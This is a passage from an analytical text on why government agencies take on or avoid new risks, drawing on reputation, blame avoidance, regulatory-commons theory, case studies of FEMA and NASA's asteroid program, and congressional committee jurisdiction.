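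Some FDA leaders still had doubts about regulating tobacco. In 2007 Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach told a House subcommittee that people might take FDA regulation as a sign that cigarettes were safe. His testimony is unusually direct evidence of concern about reputation, because he gave it before Congress had decided on the bill. However, he served under President Bush, whose administration opposed the bill, so he may have been defending the administration's position.

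### Can reputation explain any choice?

An analyst could use the FDA's desire to protect its reputation for safety to explain both why it refused to regulate tobacco and why it later claimed tobacco. If both choices support the theory, neither tests it. Maor quotes Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behavior, "look at the audience, and look at the threats", but most agencies have so many audiences that at least one will probably approve of whatever the agency does. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's FDA book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised much of the book's history but found it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do.

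One remedy is to measure an agency's reputation before it makes its choice. *Measuring Bureaucratic Reputation* describes a survey scale for citizens and for groups that deal with an agency. The scale covers Carpenter's four dimensions and adds a fifth for how people feel about the agency. If a survey showed that people trusted an agency's technical skill but doubted its honesty, an analyst could predict which parts of a new risk the agency would claim. But most citizens know little about most agencies, and researchers cannot now survey the audiences of 1977.

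News coverage lets researchers study agencies' past reputations. *The reputational dividends of collaborating with a highly reputable agency* used software to score how positive or negative the coverage of 30 federal agencies was each year from 1980 to 2013. It compared these scores with the number of formal agreements each agency had with the FDA, to see whether working with a respected partner improved an agency's image. A single score for tone can show that an agency is popular, but not whether people think it can do something no other agency can.

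Other researchers analyze what agencies write about themselves, for example by counting how often an annual report emphasizes scientific expertise or correct procedure. This shows the reputation an agency's leaders want, and comparing it with news coverage from the same years can show how it differs from the one they have. An agency that describes itself as a scientific authority while newspapers question its science would have good reason to avoid a technically difficult new risk, or to take one on to prove the newspapers wrong. The theory does not yet predict which it will do.

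## When does fear of blame keep an agency away from a risk?

A new risk can bring an agency's leaders credit or blame, and they may give more weight to the blame. *Blame avoidance* means acting to reduce the blame one would receive for a bad outcome, even if it means giving up possible credit. An agency can avoid blame by declining a risky task, but only if people would then blame someone else.

### Why losses count for more than gains

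In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' *negativity bias*, their tendency to be more sensitive to losses than to gains. Suppose a mayor could move a fire station to a neighborhood that needs it slightly more. The people who lose the station would be more likely to remember the move at the next election than the people who gain it. Expecting this, the mayor may leave the station where it is.

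Weaver thought that fear of blame leads politicians to keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass responsibility to others, or switch to whichever side is popular. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) added that negative messages about opponents appeal to politicians because people pay more attention to them.

Agency heads do not face voters themselves, but they answer to elected officials. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study by Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. An agency head might therefore expect a failure to attract more attention from politicians than a success.

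The public may divide responsibility in a similar way. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, published in *Public Management Review*, reports a survey experiment with 2,277 people in Germany. Respondents held the units that ran a service highly responsible whether it got better or worse. They held mayors less responsible overall, but more responsible when the service improved than when it got worse.

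### Three ways to avoid blame

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* sorts strategies for avoiding blame into three kinds. The examples below use the invented Products Bureau and the exploding home batteries.

- *Presentational strategies* change how people see a bad outcome. After a fatal fire, the bureau could dispute the cause or keep quiet until reporters lose interest.
- *Agency strategies* change who is formally responsible. The bureau could hire a contractor to test batteries, or argue that they are the Fire Office's job. Despite the name, politicians and companies can use these strategies too.
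- *Policy strategies* make the work easier to defend. The bureau could give its inspectors a fixed checklist. After a fire it could then show that they had followed the procedure, even if the checklist missed the fault.

Declining jurisdiction is the simplest agency strategy, because an agency that never accepts a task has no formal responsibility to pass on later. It is what Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) call *anticipatory* blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong. *Reactive* blame avoidance happens afterwards, when officials can dispute who was in charge but can no longer change it.

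### Does formal responsibility move blame?

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) tested whether politicians get less blame when someone else manages a failing service. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a town where local politicians paid for street repairs out of taxes. Everyone saw three photographs of badly damaged streets, and their average rating of the streets' quality was below 9 out of 100.

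The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 250. Three groups each read a different account of who managed the repairs from day to day, and the fourth read none. All the participants then rated how much the politicians were to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants read | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.4 |
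| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit within the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private company managed them | 77.9 |

Participants blamed politicians about 5 points more when they read that the politicians managed the repairs themselves than when they read nothing. Handing the work to a unit of the local government removed about 4 of those points. Both differences were statistically significant. When a private company managed the repairs, blame did not differ significantly from when participants read nothing or when politicians managed the repairs themselves. James and colleagues see this as partial *blame reversion*, Hood's term for blame that returns to the people who tried to pass it on. Participants may have blamed the politicians for choosing a private company.

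Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether contracting out reduces blame. Piatak and coauthors compared local governments with private contractors and found that people blame whoever provides the service directly. Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the English experiment and extended it to Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 people in total, in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*. They found some evidence that contracting out reduces blame.

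Formal responsibility therefore does affect who gets blamed, but in the English experiment it shifted only about 5 percent of the blame. The effect could be larger for an agency that declines a risk. Normaltown's politicians still paid for the streets and had chosen who would manage them, so participants had good reason to keep blaming them. An agency that never had the task would be less connected to the failure. But people might blame the agency for refusing the task if reporters found out.

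### A rule for when to own a risk

The following rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agency that cares about resources and blame should own a risk if:

*R* > *p*₁*L*₁ − *p*₀*L*₀

Here *R* is the net resources from the task, meaning the money, staff and influence left over after the agency has done the work. If the agency owns the risk, *p*₁ is the chance of a disaster while its current leaders are in office, and *L*₁ is the blame it would bear if one happened. *p*₀ and *L*₀ are the same quantities if the agency does not own the risk. The right-hand side is the extra blame the agency should expect from owning the risk.

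Suppose *R* is 5, *p*₀ is 0.10 and *L*₁ is 200. The agency could reduce the chance of a disaster to 0.02 if the risk is bounded, but only to 0.08 if it is open-ended.

| Risk | Blame if not the owner (*L*₀) | Expected blame as owner | Expected blame otherwise | Extra blame | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Claim |
| Open-ended | 20 | 16 | 2 | 14 | Avoid |
| Open-ended, blamed anyway | 150 | 16 | 15 | 1 | Claim |

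The agency claims the bounded risk because its work makes a disaster unlikely. It avoids the open-ended risk because it would bear ten times as much blame for a disaster it could do little to prevent. But if people would blame it heavily in any case, it should claim the open-ended risk too, since it gains the resources and can reduce the danger at least slightly. With these numbers, it should switch once *L*₀ exceeds 110.

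The agency's decision depends on how much ownership changes its expected blame, not on the size of the disaster. For a much worse open-ended disaster, *L*₁ might be 1,000 and *L*₀ might be 790. The agency would expect 80 units of blame if it owned the risk and 79 if it didn't. Because ownership adds only one unit, the agency should claim this risk even though it avoided the smaller one.

Under this rule, fear of blame can also keep an agency from work that would make the public much safer. If the agency could halve the chance of the smaller disaster, from 0.10 to 0.05, it would expect 10 units of blame if it owned the risk and 2 if it didn't. The extra 8 units are more than the resources are worth, so the agency would avoid the risk.

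Someone who wants the agency to take on the risk could offer it more money, help it do the work better, or make it harder to escape blame by staying out. A law that names the agency makes blame harder to escape, and a public warning addressed to the agency's head might do the same.

If declining a task reduced an agency's blame only as much as delegation did in the English experiment, *L*₀ would be about 190, and fear of blame would rarely be a reason to stay out. The theory therefore depends on cases in which an agency could expect to escape most of the blame by staying out.

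### Did FEMA decline the lead on terrorism?

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinated federal help after disasters in the 1990s, is a less clear case of blame avoidance than it looks. It has a reputation for having refused to prepare the country for terrorism, but the record does not clearly show that it refused.

*Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts 2004) draws on interviews with 23 current and former senior FEMA employees, among others. When James Lee Witt became director in 1993, Congress was unhappy with FEMA, and one committee had called it a "federal turkey farm". Witt reorganized the agency around an "all hazards" approach, which favored programs that would help in any kind of disaster. In practice this mostly meant floods, storms and earthquakes. FEMA moved more than 100 defense and security staff to other work, and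 nearly 40 percent of the employees with security clearances lost them.

Terrorism was becoming a more prominent concern at the same time, after the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a hearing record, the president made the FBI the lead agency for *crisis management* in 1995, which meant preventing attacks and catching the people responsible. FEMA became the lead agency for *consequence management*, which meant protecting lives, restoring services and providing relief after an attack.

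FEMA kept that lead throughout the decade and even defended it. In 1999 the Pentagon was setting up National Guard teams to respond to chemical and biological attacks. A Los Angeles Times opinion article that year, *'Who's in Charge?' Not the Best Response Tactic*, reported that FEMA and FBI officials had complained to GAO about the teams.

From Roberts's account, FEMA seems to have turned down an offer to train local firefighters, police and medical workers for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A 1996 law gave the main training program to the Defense Department, and GAO reports that the program moved to the Justice Department on October 1, 2000.

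Roberts found two different reasons for FEMA's reluctance. A former civil defense official said he twice asked Witt to take on the training, and Witt refused both times. In this account, Witt thought FEMA lacked the resources to do the job properly, though it had the authority. But FEMA's general counsel cited a lack of authority in November 1996, after Richard Clarke of the National Security Council asked what prevented FEMA from doing more about terrorism. The lawyer said FEMA generally had no authority to spend money on preparedness before a disaster threatened, and that other agencies should request funds for their own preparations.

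Witt denied avoiding the work. He told Roberts that he had asked Attorney General Janet Reno to move the Justice Department's preparedness office to FEMA, and that she had refused. Neither witness is neutral. Witt was speaking in 2004, after the September 11 attacks had made any earlier refusal look much worse, and the former official came from the part of FEMA that Witt had cut. Witt also advised his successor to bring the Justice office into FEMA. This supports his account, although he would no longer have had to run the office himself.

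Testimony at the 1999 hearing shows that FEMA was not publicly seeking the training program that year, but Witt could still have asked Reno for the office in private. The chairman, Christopher Shays, thought FEMA was the logical home for the training and asked, "why DOJ and not FEMA?" A Defense Department official answered that Justice already gave out equipment grants, so moving the training there would give local responders a single place to go. Witt, Reno, Clarke and other officials had discussed the transfer the summer before and agreed to it in principle. FEMA's witness, Catherine Light, testified that the agency "strongly supports" the transfer, but officials usually defend a decision that the administration has already made.

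FEMA probably declined to run the training at some point in the 1990s, but it did not decline the lead for responding to a terrorist attack.

### Was FEMA avoiding blame?

Nobody in these accounts gives fear of blame as the reason an agency avoided a risk. That is weak evidence against this motive, because few officials would admit to it.

A lack of money is a plausible but incomplete reason. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1998) reports that the Defense Department received $36 million for the program in fiscal 1997, and that its total cost could exceed $167 million. Whoever led the program could expect substantial funding, though FEMA could not be sure that Congress would give it the same amount. Funding was a problem for a similar office, the National Domestic Preparedness Office, which the Justice Department created in 1998 to coordinate federal help for local responders. According to Government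 Executive's *Uncoordinated* (2002), the Clinton administration never gave the office its own budget and paid for it out of the FBI's. FEMA also lacked suitable staff, but this was partly Witt's own doing, since he had just moved its security specialists to other work.

FEMA's mission explains its reluctance to take on terrorism better than fear of blame does. Witt often pointed out that only two of the more than 500 emergencies and major disasters that FEMA responded to in the 1990s were terrorist attacks. Training people to handle nerve gas would have done little for flood victims, and it would have revived the kind of security work he had just cut back. Wilson would have expected an agency to resist such a task, even with funding. A member of FEMA's national security division thought the agency needed "a kick in the pants" from the 1997 plan that set out its terrorism duties, but FEMA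 made no major changes in response.

Fear of blame fits the case less well than it first appears. FEMA was going to lead the response to an attack no matter who did the training. If badly trained firefighters had died in a gas attack, people would probably have blamed FEMA as well as the agency that trained them. So *L*₀ was high, and by the rule FEMA should have wanted control of the training. Shays made almost the same point when he told Light that someone else would do the training but FEMA would have to deal with the consequences.

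The blame explanation works better if Witt expected people to blame the trainers if training failed. He may also have worried that a large terrorism program would distract FEMA from hurricanes, and that it would certainly be blamed for handling them badly. In that case he would have been avoiding blame over floods and storms rather than terrorism.

The next director's actions suggest that a director's own priorities mattered a great deal. Joe Allbaugh, who had managed George W. Bush's election campaign, replaced Witt in 2001 and wanted FEMA to do more about terrorism. On May 8, four months before the September 11 attacks, he reestablished an Office of National Preparedness, mainly to train local responders. FEMA could probably expect about as much blame for an attack as it had under Witt. But Allbaugh had a new president's backing, so he may have expected more resources for the work than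 Witt did.

### Can a disaster be good for an agency?

One objection to the whole theory is that disasters also bring agencies credit and money. FEMA itself became popular by responding to them. In August 1993 it sent twelve truckloads of supplies to North Carolina before Hurricane Emily arrived, and a year later President Clinton suggested it might be the most popular agency in the federal government. Roberts adds that the government was also declaring more disasters and spending more on them, and that no catastrophic disaster struck during Witt's eight years.

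But nobody blames FEMA for causing a hurricane, so the agency can look good by responding quickly. When an agency's job was to prevent a terrorist attack or an industrial accident, the event itself looks like a failure. The objection is therefore stronger for agencies that respond to disasters than for agencies that are supposed to prevent them. This may be another reason FEMA was comfortable with consequence management.

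An agency that fails to prevent a disaster may still grow afterwards. The FBI faced heavy criticism over September 11, yet it hired 900 new agents in 2002. The rule can account for this by subtracting the expected gain from the blame. If the owner of the open-ended risk expected a disaster to bring it new resources worth 150, its net loss from a disaster would be 50 instead of 200. Its expected loss as owner would fall from 16 to 4, only 2 more than if it stayed out, so it should claim the risk.

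In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves 2022), elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. This is evidence about what leaders should say once a crisis has begun, but it does not show that they would have been worse off if the crisis had been someone else's responsibility from the start.

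The people blamed for a disaster may also not be the ones who benefit from the larger budget. An agency head may have to resign within weeks, while the money goes to a successor a year later. Career staff are more likely to still be there when the money arrives, so they may be more willing than their director to take on a dangerous task, even if both expect the same disaster.

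## Why do some risks have many agencies and no owner?

When five agencies each have some authority over a danger, each may expect the others to get most of the blame for a disaster. Each can stay out for sensible reasons, and the danger becomes an *orphan issue*, a problem that involves several agencies but that none treats as its own.

US law often divides authority among agencies, partly because different congressional committees write the laws. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. A reviewer on Jotwell, a review site for law professors, counts fifteen federal agencies with a role in food safety and twelve that deal with exports. President Obama once joked that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

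### Wicked problems

Some problems are hard to assign to one agency because people disagree about what the problem is. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called these *wicked* problems, meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrasted wicked problems with *tame* ones, such as solving an equation, where everyone can tell what the task is and when it is done. Three of the properties they described affect whether an agency will take on a problem.

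A wicked problem has no agreed definition, and each definition points to a different solution. If poverty is mainly a lack of income, the agency that pays benefits should deal with it. If it is mainly a lack of skills, the job belongs to the education or labor department. An agency that wants to avoid the problem can choose a definition that makes it someone else's.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience rather than when they have finished. They have no final test of success either, because a policy keeps having effects for years and a late effect may outweigh all the early ones. These two properties are much the same as those that make a risk open-ended.

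Agencies do take on wicked problems. The FBI took on drug trafficking once it had found a part of the problem that it could measure. A wicked problem is therefore more likely to be left without an owner if no agency can find a part of it to measure.

### The regulatory commons

In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the law professor William Buzbee explained how a problem can go unregulated even when many regulators could act on it. He adapted the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. Regulators who share a problem have the opposite incentive. Each bears the full burden of acting and gets only part of the credit, so they do too little.

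In the invented case of the exploding home batteries, the Fire Office, the Products Bureau, the Energy Department and the housing department each have some authority. If the Fire Office pushes for a strict safety standard, it has to pay for the research and deal with angry manufacturers. If fires then become less common, the other three will claim some of the credit. The Fire Office also cannot control the other agencies. The Energy Department might subsidize a cheaper battery that the standard does not cover, in which case the standard would achieve little. If the Fire Office does nothing, few people will blame it in particular, because three other agencies did nothing too.

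Suppose that solving the problem would earn 20 units of credit, shared equally among the agencies, and that the agency that acts would lose 6 units. A single agency in charge would gain 20 and lose 6, so it should act. With four agencies, each would gain only 5, so none should act alone, even though the total credit is more than three times the loss.

Even when one agency's share of the benefit is larger than the cost, each would still prefer that another agency pay. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose every agency gains *b* if at least one acts, and acting costs *c*. If *n* identical agencies decide separately and each is equally likely to act, the chance that nobody acts is:

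(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the chance that nobody does the work is 16 percent with two agencies, 32 percent with five and 37 percent with fifteen. Real agencies can talk to one another, so the model fits best when a danger is new and they have not yet met to discuss it.

Buzbee's argument conflicts with theories in which officials compete for credit and so regulate too much. Downs, for example, would expect agencies at the edges of a new risk to fight over it. Both can be right about different risks, because a single agency can win the credit for solving a visible problem that has a quick solution. There is also evidence that agencies sometimes cooperate voluntarily. *When we walk in the White House* cites a finding by Saito (2020) that they begin most joint policymaking without a formal requirement from Congress or the president. But that research covers only cases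 in which agencies made policy together, so it cannot show how many problems they all left alone.

### Avoiding a problem and failing to see it

Buzbee's regulators know about the problem and decide it is not worth their effort. An agency may also do nothing because it has not noticed the problem. Tobias Bach, Kai Wegrich and Martin Lodge distinguish these two reasons for inaction in an article for the magazine *Risk & Regulation* (2018). They class turf fights and the denial of responsibility as bureaucratic politics, and they use *blind spot* to mean a real inability to detect a problem, which they describe as "not seeing the not seeing".

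An agency's blind spots often come from its dominant profession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, regulators used models in which banks were able and willing to manage their own risks. A regulator who took that for granted had little reason to look for banks that were failing to do so.

Bach and his coauthors also use *underlap* for a problem that no organization wants to deal with. They find it much more common than overlap, though their article gives no figures. Many laws give several agencies authority over the same activity, but underlap can still occur in practice because an agency can have authority over a problem and assign nobody to work on it.

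Avoiding a problem and not seeing it require different remedies. Making blame harder to escape should push an agency to act on a problem it is deliberately avoiding. But it will not help an agency that does not see the problem, because that agency instead needs staff from other professions or outsiders who challenge its assumptions. Bach and his coauthors warn that formal procedures, such as required impact assessments, are unreliable because agencies learn to comply without changing what they do.

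An agency's records can sometimes show whether it overlooked a danger or saw it and left it to others. A legal memo explaining why a danger is another agency's job is good evidence that someone saw it. FEMA's general counsel gave the White House that kind of explanation about terrorism in 1996, so FEMA had not overlooked the threat.

Other cases are harder to classify because some people in an agency see a problem that its leaders do not. *Overlooking the obvious* (van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) examines two Dutch scandals of this type. The tax authority's fraud checks led it to reclaim thousands of euros unjustly from vulnerable families. Lower-level officials had long noted problems with the checks, but top officials did not act. In Groningen province, experts had established that gas extraction was causing serious earthquakes well before senior decision-makers treated the matter as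 urgent. Both scandals involved harm from existing policies, but they suggest that a warning about a new danger could be overlooked in the same way, especially if it comes from staff whose unit has a different job.

### What can a lead agency do?

The usual remedy for scattered authority is to name a *lead agency*, which coordinates the others on a shared problem. Congress can name one in a statute, and the president can do so through an executive order, a directive or a letter from a White House office.

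The title of lead agency can carry very different amounts of power. At a minimum, the lead calls meetings and collects reports, and the other agencies can ignore its plan. A stronger lead can review the others' budgets, as the White House drug policy office does when it certifies whether agencies' drug budgets are adequate. The strongest can also move money between agencies or give orders to their staff. This is rare, because Congress appropriates money to each agency for stated purposes and each agency's staff answer to its own head.

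Naming a lead agency can help even if it has no such powers. In the volunteer's dilemma, agencies fail to act partly because each hopes that another will. Once the Fire Office is publicly put in charge of batteries, it can no longer hope for that, and reporters know whom to call after a fire.

But the same announcement may make the job unattractive. A lead agency without power takes more of the blame for a disaster but can do little to make one less likely, which should lead agencies to avoid the role. Meanwhile, the other agencies can feel that the problem is no longer theirs. Earlier attempts at coordination show that a formal arrangement can have little effect. The National Domestic Preparedness Office had no budget of its own, and the DEA's head was supposed to report through the FBI's director but never did.

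In its 2012 guide to interagency collaboration, GAO advises agencies to choose a leader and to agree in writing on the results they want, who does what, how to fund and staff the work, and how to hold one another accountable. An interagency group can have a leader without having settled most of the rest, so each item is worth checking when a lead agency takes charge of a new risk, as the AI center at Commerce did in 2024 with a taskforce on testing AI models.

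The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that merging agencies will not solve the problem either. A merger moves the boundaries between agencies, but a large problem will still cross some of them. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they recommend three kinds of tools:

- *Interaction requirements* make one agency consult another before it acts. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, a federal agency must consult wildlife officials before approving a project that may harm a protected species.
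- *Interagency agreements* set out in writing who will do what. They are quick to make, but courts generally do not enforce them.
- *Joint policymaking* has agencies write a rule together. The Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency did this in 2010 for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy.

These tools work best when at least one agency already wants to act. A duty to consult applies only once an agency proposes something, and two agencies that both want to avoid a risk have no reason to sign an agreement about it. Congress or the president usually has to choose an owner for an orphan issue first.

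### How asteroid impact found an owner

An asteroid wider than about 140 meters could devastate a region, and one wider than a kilometer could cause a global disaster. For decades, no US agency had the job of preventing such an impact. NASA now has part of that job, which it gained in stages.

In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue the largest asteroids, those wider than a kilometer, within ten years, and NASA opened a program office in 1998. A 2005 law set a much harder goal, giving NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of *near-Earth objects* at least 140 meters wide. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near Earth. The law also required NASA to recommend how to do the survey and propose a budget.

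NASA did neither. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) recommended continuing the existing program, which cost $4.1 million a year, and concluded that because of its budget NASA "cannot initiate a new program at this time". The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007) noted that the report contained no recommended option or cost estimate. NASA also tried to withhold from the public the full 272-page study on which its short report was based, according to FAS's *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*.

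The report shows the logic of the regulatory commons. NASA calculated that two observatories other agencies might build could complete 83 percent of the survey by 2020 if they shared observing time. But neither project had full approval, and both had other purposes. NASA also proposed making the task smaller by counting only objects that come close enough to Earth's orbit to be dangerous. This would have cut the number from about 100,000 to about 20,000.

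Niskanen's model is consistent with an agency refusing an unfunded task, but not with it refusing an invitation to say how much money it would need. An agency that wanted the largest possible budget would have sent Congress an expensive plan. But the White House budget office normally reviews what agencies send to Congress, so the reluctance may not have been NASA's alone.

In 2008, Congress gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) two years to recommend which agency should protect the country from an approaching object and which should carry out a deflection, with the option of naming the same agency for both (law reproduced by the National Space Society). In October 2010, a new law required OSTP to assign these roles, rather than just recommend agencies for them, by September 2012 (Counsel Stack's *Near-Earth object survey and policy with respect to threats posed*).

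In letters to Congress on October 15, 2010, OSTP's director, John Holdren, explained what agencies would do if an object threatened Earth. NASA would notify FEMA, FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries. *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats* noted that the letters did not settle who would deflect or destroy the object. NASA would only lead the analysis of how to do so.

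The assignment therefore divided an orphan issue into bounded tasks, each similar to work an agency already did. NASA finds objects in space, FEMA passes on warnings and the State Department talks to foreign governments. No agency was made responsible for the task that had no precedent.

NASA's budget for the work grew about tenfold:

| Fiscal year | Budget for near-Earth objects |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $4 million |
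| 2010 | $5.8 million |
| 2011–2013 | About $20 million a year |
| 2014 | $40 million |
| 2016 | $50 million |

The timing doesn't quite support crediting the 2010 assignment for this budget growth. Reich's *NASA to lead global asteroid response* reports that Holdren, in his letters, cited an increase to $20.3 million that the president had already requested. The budget doubled again after a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA was also planning to capture a small asteroid for astronauts to visit, so finding asteroids had become useful for human spaceflight, which is much closer to its mission than civil protection.

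More money did not immediately produce a well-run asteroid program at NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) found that the program had one employee at headquarters, who oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards in fiscal 2013. It had no formal agreements with the Defense Department or the National Science Foundation, whose telescopes could have helped. NASA had found only about 10 percent of the asteroids wider than 140 meters and was spending about $1 million a year on ways to deflect asteroids or limit the damage from an impact.

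In January 2016 NASA announced a Planetary Defense Coordination Office. An advisory task force had recommended one in 2010, with a budget of about $250 million a year, five times what the program received in 2016. The office gave the risk from near-Earth objects a recognizable owner, and its planetary defense officer helped lead the White House working group on a national strategy (*White House Releases National NEO Preparedness Strategy*). Many agencies were still involved, and officials from the Commerce, Interior, State, Defense and Homeland Security departments contributed to OSTP's *National Near-Earth Object Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan* (2018).

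NASA has since taken on some of the deflection work too. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. But the 2007 report rated nuclear explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it analyzed. NASA has no nuclear weapons, so in some emergencies it would depend on the departments that have them.

Asteroid impact was an unusually easy risk to assign to an agency. The survey has an agreed target, its progress can be reported as a percentage, no industry opposes it, and NASA already employed people who study asteroids. The case shows that Congress can turn a neglected risk into an agency's job by asking repeatedly and funding the work. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for a wicked problem.

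### When is it safer to have several agencies?

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that reformers were too quick to remove overlap between agencies. Engineers give an aircraft backup systems so that it can keep flying if one part fails, and Landau thought governments could become more reliable in the same way. If two agencies work independently and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a danger, the chance that both miss it is only 1 percent.

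Redundancy depends on each agency doing the whole job. Freeman and Rossi distinguish it from *shared regulatory space*, in which agencies have related roles but may be unable to replace one another. The table compares the two, assuming that each agency has an independent 10 percent chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One agency does the whole job | 10% |
| Three agencies each do the whole job | 0.1% |
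| Three agencies each do a different, essential part | 27% |

An official who describes a fragmented system as a set of backups may therefore be using an argument for the second arrangement to defend the third.

Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of true backups. If half of each agency's 10 percent chance of failure comes from an assumption that both agencies share, the chance that both fail is a little over 5 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would be if their failures were independent. A second agency adds more protection if it hires from a different profession or uses different data.

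Backup agencies may also make less effort because they rely on each other. The political scientist Michael Ting showed in a 2003 model that this collective-action problem can make several agencies less effective than one. In his model, redundancy helps a political leader most when no agency shares the leader's goals. If one already does, adding others can do more harm than good. In the example above, two agencies are worse than a single careful one if relying on each other raises each one's chance of failure above about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 0.32 is just over the careful agency's 0.1 chance of failure.

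The asteroid program has a good example of useful overlap. On January 1, 2014, astronomers in Arizona spotted an asteroid two or three meters wide heading for Earth. The Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts and NASA's program office in California each calculated its path independently, and both correctly predicted that it would hit the atmosphere that day. Because each team did the whole calculation, it could catch the other's mistakes. In the report that describes this case, the inspector general also recommended that NASA make its observatories coordinate to avoid duplicating effort. Coordination could save telescope time, but applying the same rule to the orbit calculations would remove this check for mistakes.

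## How do congressional committees affect which agency gets a risk?

Congress can assign an orphan issue to an agency, but its members usually work on the problem in committees first. Each committee has a *jurisdiction*, the subjects it is allowed to handle, and an agency answers mainly to the committees whose jurisdictions cover its work. So when members choose an agency for a new risk, they also choose which committees will oversee that work.

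### How committees gain jurisdiction

The political scientist David King argued in his 1997 book *Turf Wars* that committees gain jurisdiction in two ways. The first is the formal rules of the House and Senate, which list each committee's subjects. House rules explicitly assign NIST to the Science Committee, for example, and assign "interstate and foreign commerce generally" to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The rules rarely change, and they can't list dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

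The second way is through precedent. When a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to a committee, a step called *referral*. In the House, the Speaker formally decides where bills go, but the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes nearly all referrals and sends bills where similar ones went before. If there are no similar bills, the parliamentarian chooses the committee that covers the closest subjects, and that choice becomes a precedent for the next bill.

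Members can influence which committee gets a bill. Suppose a member of the committee that oversees the invented Products Bureau wants the bureau to handle exploding home batteries. The member could hold hearings on battery fires to show that the committee has expertise, then write a bill that amends the product safety law the committee already handles. If the bill amended an energy law instead, it would probably go to another committee. After a few referrals, batteries would be part of the member's committee's jurisdiction. King found that when the House rewrote its rules, it mostly wrote down jurisdiction that committees had already won in this way.

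Two AI bills that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026 went to different committees. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the AI center at Commerce into law. It amends a 2020 statute on AI research, and the House referred it only to the Science Committee. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* would regulate the most capable models, and its text describes its subject as AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to Energy and Commerce, and also to Science. The phrase is weak evidence that the sponsors wanted Energy and Commerce, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce and many bills use similar words for that reason.

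Broad bills can go to many committees. According to congress.wiki, the House referred Rep. Michael Baumgartner's September 2025 AI bill to the Science Committee and eleven others, including Armed Services, Judiciary and Veterans' Affairs. If each committee independently had a 70 percent chance of approving a bill, a bill that needed two committees would have a 49 percent chance, and one that needed all twelve about 1 percent. The real odds are better because the Speaker can set deadlines for the additional committees. Still, a bill that gives an agency a bounded task is more likely to fit within one committee's jurisdiction than a bill about an open-ended risk.

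### Why members care which agency gets the work

J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2003) argued in *The Congressional Competition to Control Delegated Power* that congressional committees compete to influence how an agency uses the power Congress has given it. Committees can hold hearings, question the agency's head and demand reports. As a result, the agency may do something that the majority who passed the law did not want.

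Members therefore have a reason to give a new task to an agency their own committee oversees. They can keep influencing the work after the law has passed and claim credit for it. Companies affected by the law will also want to talk to them, and may donate to their campaigns.

Competition among committees can lead Congress to put an agency in charge of a neglected risk. In what Buzbee calls a regulatory commons, no agency acts because each would get only part of the credit. A committee that oversees one of those agencies may expect to get more of the credit itself, which gives its members a reason to write a law putting that agency in charge.

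The same motive can lead a committee to hold up a bill that would give the work to an agency it does not oversee, even if its members agree that someone should do it. Committees can also compromise by giving each of their agencies a part, as they have long done in US financial regulation. The agriculture committees oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, because futures trading began with farm products, while the banking and financial services committees oversee the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many reformers wanted to merge the two agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress kept both, and its 2010 reform law divided authority between them over swaps, a type of financial contract.

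### Homeland Security's many overseers

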